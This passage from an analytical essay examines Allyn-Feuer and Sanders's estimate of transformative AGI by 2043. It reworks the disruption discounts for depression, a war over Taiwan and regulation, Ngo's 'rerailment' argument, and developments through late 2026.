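Suppose there is a 2% chance that AGI is that easy, and that the technical steps would then have a 40% chance of finishing on time. If AGI is not that easy, their chance is 0.27%. The total is still about 1.06%, but AGI is easy in three quarters of the on-track futures. In many of those, it might arrive years before the deadline, leaving time to recover from a war or a slump.

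Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption of a late arrival makes sense if they are sure how hard the problem is, but it makes much less sense if most of their 1% comes from the possibility that they have misjudged the difficulty. If futures where the problem turns out to be easy had a 72% chance of avoiding derailment, as in their estimate for 2100, and the others kept the 37.7% chance, the headline estimate would be 0.67%. These inputs are invented, but they change the estimate more than any plausible correction for Taiwan would.

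### Readers who are more optimistic about the technology

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own probabilities. A reader who gives the technical steps a 50% chance and keeps the published discounts for disruption gets 50% × 37.7%, or 19%. But such a reader will usually expect a good part of that 50% to come from AGI arriving in the 2030s, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that the discounts should be smaller if it arrives earlier.

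With the 72% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2100 estimate, the same reader would get 36%. The right figure for disruption could be higher still, because 72% covers nearly eight decades of possible disasters and AGI due in 2033 would face only one. Replacing 37.7% with 72% adds 17 percentage points to this reader's forecast, but would raise the paper's own estimate only from 0.40% to 0.76%.

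## Are the discounts too pessimistic and one-sided?

Critics also complained that the disruption risks are too high, and that the estimate includes separate factors for harmful shocks but none for helpful ones. Both complaints would stand even if every probability were properly conditional. Reducing the discounts can't raise the estimate above 1.06%, the figure for the technical steps alone. Adding helpful shocks could raise it higher, because they could make the technical steps succeed by 2043 in futures where those steps would otherwise have failed.

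### The exchange about depression

The most detailed argument about the size of a discount concerned the smallest one, for severe depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 10% chance of a severe depression within 20 years, and assume that half of such depressions would delay transformative AGI past 2043. One forum commenter disputed both numbers. The commenter argued that a severe depression should be much less likely than in the past once AI can do, say, a fifth of the tasks people did in 2022, and that investors would be slow to abandon the one technology heading for AGI.

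As evidence, the commenter said that financial crises don't seem to slow the growth of scientific papers, patent applications, researchers per person, the size of AI models and their training datasets, or the ratings of chess programs. The commenter guessed that perhaps 1 in 10 such crises would derail transformative AGI, instead of 1 in 2.

This evidence comes mostly from ordinary recessions, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already leave out of their count. Chess programs and AI models have existed only since the middle of the twentieth century, and no slump since then has been as bad as the 1930s, when US patent applications fell sharply. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have evidence from only one depression, so their estimate of 1 in 2 is not much better supported.

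The disagreement hardly affects the forecast. At 1 in 10, the risk of derailment by depression is 10% × 10% = 1%, and the headline estimate rises from 0.40% to 0.42%. Removing depression from the list also gives 0.42% after rounding.

This dispute came from a larger disagreement about how much AI would speed up its own development before becoming transformative. Sanders agreed that increasingly useful systems would appear by 2030 and 2035, but expected them to continue the existing trend in productivity. If AI automated half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, which Sanders didn't find "path-breaking". The commenter replied that an AGI hired at a human wage could work around the clock, giving it perhaps three or four times a person's output, and that companies could copy it at will.

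Sanders answered that even a fourfold boost to labor might not change much if AI research depends equally on labor and capital and faces diminishing returns. In a standard economic model with equal weights on the two, quadrupling labor alone doubles output. That doubling could make up for a few lost years only if the original forecast left it out, and Sanders says the forecast already assumes that early AGI will rapidly accelerate progress. If researchers were going to work at double speed anyway, a three-year interruption still delays them by three years.

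### How long a delay would have to be

Another commenter thought only something like a full nuclear exchange could delay AGI past 2043. Prometheus, who had asked for a single probability of disruption, thought a war might set progress back by five years but not by 20. But a five-year delay would push transformative AGI past 2043 if it was otherwise due in 2039.

The table shows how much the amount of slack matters, using three invented patterns for when transformative AGI would arrive without disruption. Each percentage is the share of on-track futures that would miss the deadline if a disruption before AGI caused a delay of the given length.

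| Arrival without disruption | 3-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% in the last five years, the rest spread over the ten before | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Spread evenly over the last 15 years | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Spread evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2035 | 0% | 0% | 29% |

The nuclear-exchange view makes sense for someone who believes the bottom row, but it doesn't work against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expect something more like the top row.

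Even in the top row, however, their discount for war looks high. They give a severe war a 75% chance of causing a derailment, which in that row would require a delay of almost nine years. If 90% of on-track arrivals fell in the last five years, a delay of a little over four years would be enough. Sanders spoke of a few years' delay from losing Taiwan's chip factories, so 75% seems too high unless the delay were longer than that or there were very little slack.

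A reader who accepts the nuclear-exchange view should drop nearly all of the war discount. *Formosa*, a forum post on the dangers of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, estimates that an invasion would add only 0.9 percentage points to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population by 2100. Without any discount for war, the estimate for 2043 would be 0.57%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate rises to 41% for 2100. Slack accounts for part of the rise, but most of it comes from the technical steps, whose combined probability must reach about 57% by then. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought" and said one reason for the increase was the chance to recover from rare setbacks.

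If the discounts are twice as large as they should be, every derailment risk should be halved. That raises the chance of avoiding all five from 37.7% to 64%, and the estimate for 2043 from 0.40% to 0.67%. The relative change is large, but the estimate is still below 1%, as the paper claims.

### War as an accelerator

The commenter who disputed the depression figure also pointed out that the estimate has a separate factor for a war over Taiwan holding AI back, but none for the war speeding it up. A forecaster can only count a speedup in the technical steps, and may easily forget to. When Sanders asked for a number, the commenter guessed a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The chance would be higher if the war began by 2030 and close to zero if it began in 2041.

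Traders in a play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave a similar probability, 18%, that military research would speed up AI more than disrupted chip supplies would slow it. They staked so little that the agreement is weak evidence.

Governments have funded major technical projects in wartime before. During the Second World War, the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. But neither project lost its main source of parts, as AI developers might in a war over Taiwan.

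The timing of a war over Taiwan also matters. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China may escalate over Taiwan before its leaders start to take AI seriously. Some prominent forecasters had moved their expected dates for superintelligence into the 2030s, which leaves more time for a war to start for reasons unrelated to AI. An early war would leave more time to rebuild chip production and benefit from military research.

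On a rough calculation, a 20% chance that war speeds up AI could be enough to offset the war discount. In the earlier example of 10,000 futures, removing that discount would add about 17 successes. But 9,894 of the futures are not on track to begin with. If war breaks out in 30% of those and speeds up AI in a fifth of the wars, about 600 futures would have faster progress. Only 17 of them, or about 3%, would need to meet the deadline for war to add as many successes as it removes.

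Sanders's guess for 2053 is 2.6 percentage points higher than the estimate for 2043. If a war brought AI forward by ten years, transformative AGI might therefore arrive by 2043 in an extra 2% to 3% of the futures the war affected, which would nearly cancel the harm. But ten years is a lot to gain from a war that might not start until the 2030s. War probably still lowers the estimate, but by less than the published discount.

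### The rerailment calculation

Ngo turned the complaint about one-sidedness into an alternative forecast. Besides the chance of being on track and the chance of derailment, he wanted a chance of "rerailment", meaning that an extreme event speeds progress up enough to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. He suggested an international race to AGI, a superintelligent but expensive AGI that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. With a 5% chance for each, the probability of at least one rerailment is

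1 − 0.95³ = 14%,

and the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is

0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14%.

This is more than 30 times the published estimate. Lowering the three chances to 1% each still gives about 3%.

Such small allowances dominate because only 106 of 10,000 futures are successes that derailments could remove, while rerailments could turn any of the other 9,894 into successes. Three rerailment chances of 5% each would add about 1,410 successes, and three of 1% each would add about 290. A combined chance of 0.4% would be enough to double the estimate.

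Christiano expected disruptions to slow technology down more often than they speed it up, but added that they "tend to pull tiny probabilities up by adding uncertainty". Suppose the forecast for transformative AGI is a bell curve centered on 2080 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16 years. The chance of arrival by the start of 2043 is then about 1%. Now add shocks that delay AGI by three years on average, with a standard deviation of ten years. The average date moves to 2083, yet the chance of arrival by the start of 2043 rises to 1.7% because the curve is wider.

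Ngo's calculation repeats some of the faults that critics found in the original estimate. It treats the three accelerators as independent, although a race between governments would probably bring an investment boom. If all three always occurred together, Ngo's estimate would be 5.3% instead of 14%. The calculation also counts every rerailed future as a success. If rerailment only puts a future on track, a pandemic or a ban could still stop it. Applying the published discounts to the rerailed futures gives 5.7%.

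Distance from the deadline is a bigger problem. Ngo anticipated the reply that on-track futures would barely meet the deadline while many others would miss it by decades, which makes derailment much easier than rerailment. He accepted this, given the paper's technical estimates, but thought that even a very small chance of rerailment would change the result.

Sanders's guess of 3% for 2053 provides a test of the reply. If some event brought transformative AGI forward by ten years in every future, the estimate for 2043 would rise to 3%. To reach 14%, accelerators would have to bring AGI about by 2043 in many futures where it would otherwise arrive after 2053. If accelerators occurred in 14% of futures and brought AGI forward by exactly ten years in each, the estimate would be only about 0.8%.

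This test relies on a casual guess and assumes that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about how far away transformative AGI is. Still, it suggests that 5% for each accelerator is much too high on their view of the technology, and that even 1% is generous. A race or a boom might save several years, but saving several decades would probably require an AI that could do most of the remaining research itself. Sanders doubts that this would be quick, and expects the world to keep using semiconductor transistors for at least 15 years even with superhuman AGI.

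Sanders nevertheless conceded the main point to Ngo. The paper had not explicitly given any probability to these scenarios, and Sanders called it "very reasonable" to add them, which would produce "much higher numbers". Ngo cared about whether the answer was 3%, 30% or 60%, which he thought depended mainly on the technical steps. He didn't care much whether it was below 1% or about 3%.

### Developments since 2023

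No government has yet passed a law that comes close to derailing AI. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't limit how capable models may become. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

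If the 30% risk of derailment by regulation had been spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years would reduce it to about 25%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation to become more likely as AI becomes more alarming. That makes the early years the safest, so getting through them should reduce the risk by less.

Two of Ngo's accelerators already exist in a milder form. President Trump said in early November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). Investment has also grown enormously, with Anthropic alone disclosing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). A forecaster working today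 should include this competition and spending in the technical estimates, and adding them again as possible rerailments would count them twice.

The evidence on AI as a scientist is mixed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. But unlike proofs, chips and robots need factories and physical tests. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code.

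The investment boom may also raise the risk of depression. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one area could spread more easily as a result.

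AI may make the economy more productive, but disappointing profits could also cause a crash, which weakens the commenter's case that progress toward AGI makes a depression less likely. Such a crash would hit AI funding harder than the 2008 crisis did. Another forum writer guessed that a 50% fall in AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years. In the top row of the table above, a two-year delay would derail 24% of on-track futures, which is between the commenter's 1 in 10 and the paper's 1 in 2. That guess is about a fall in share prices, though, and a depression could last longer.

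The discounts will also need revising if transformative AGI looks likely to arrive sooner than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In the 2023 discussion, Sanders listed things that AI would not be able to do by 2030, including driving in any country, cleaning Sanders's home, teaching people to swim, and doing all of Sanders's 2023 job at OpenAI. The prediction about the job looks the most likely to fail, because AI now writes much of the leading companies' code. But Decrypt also reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI could do everything on the list by 2030, a delay of a few years would be much less likely to push transformative AGI past 2043.
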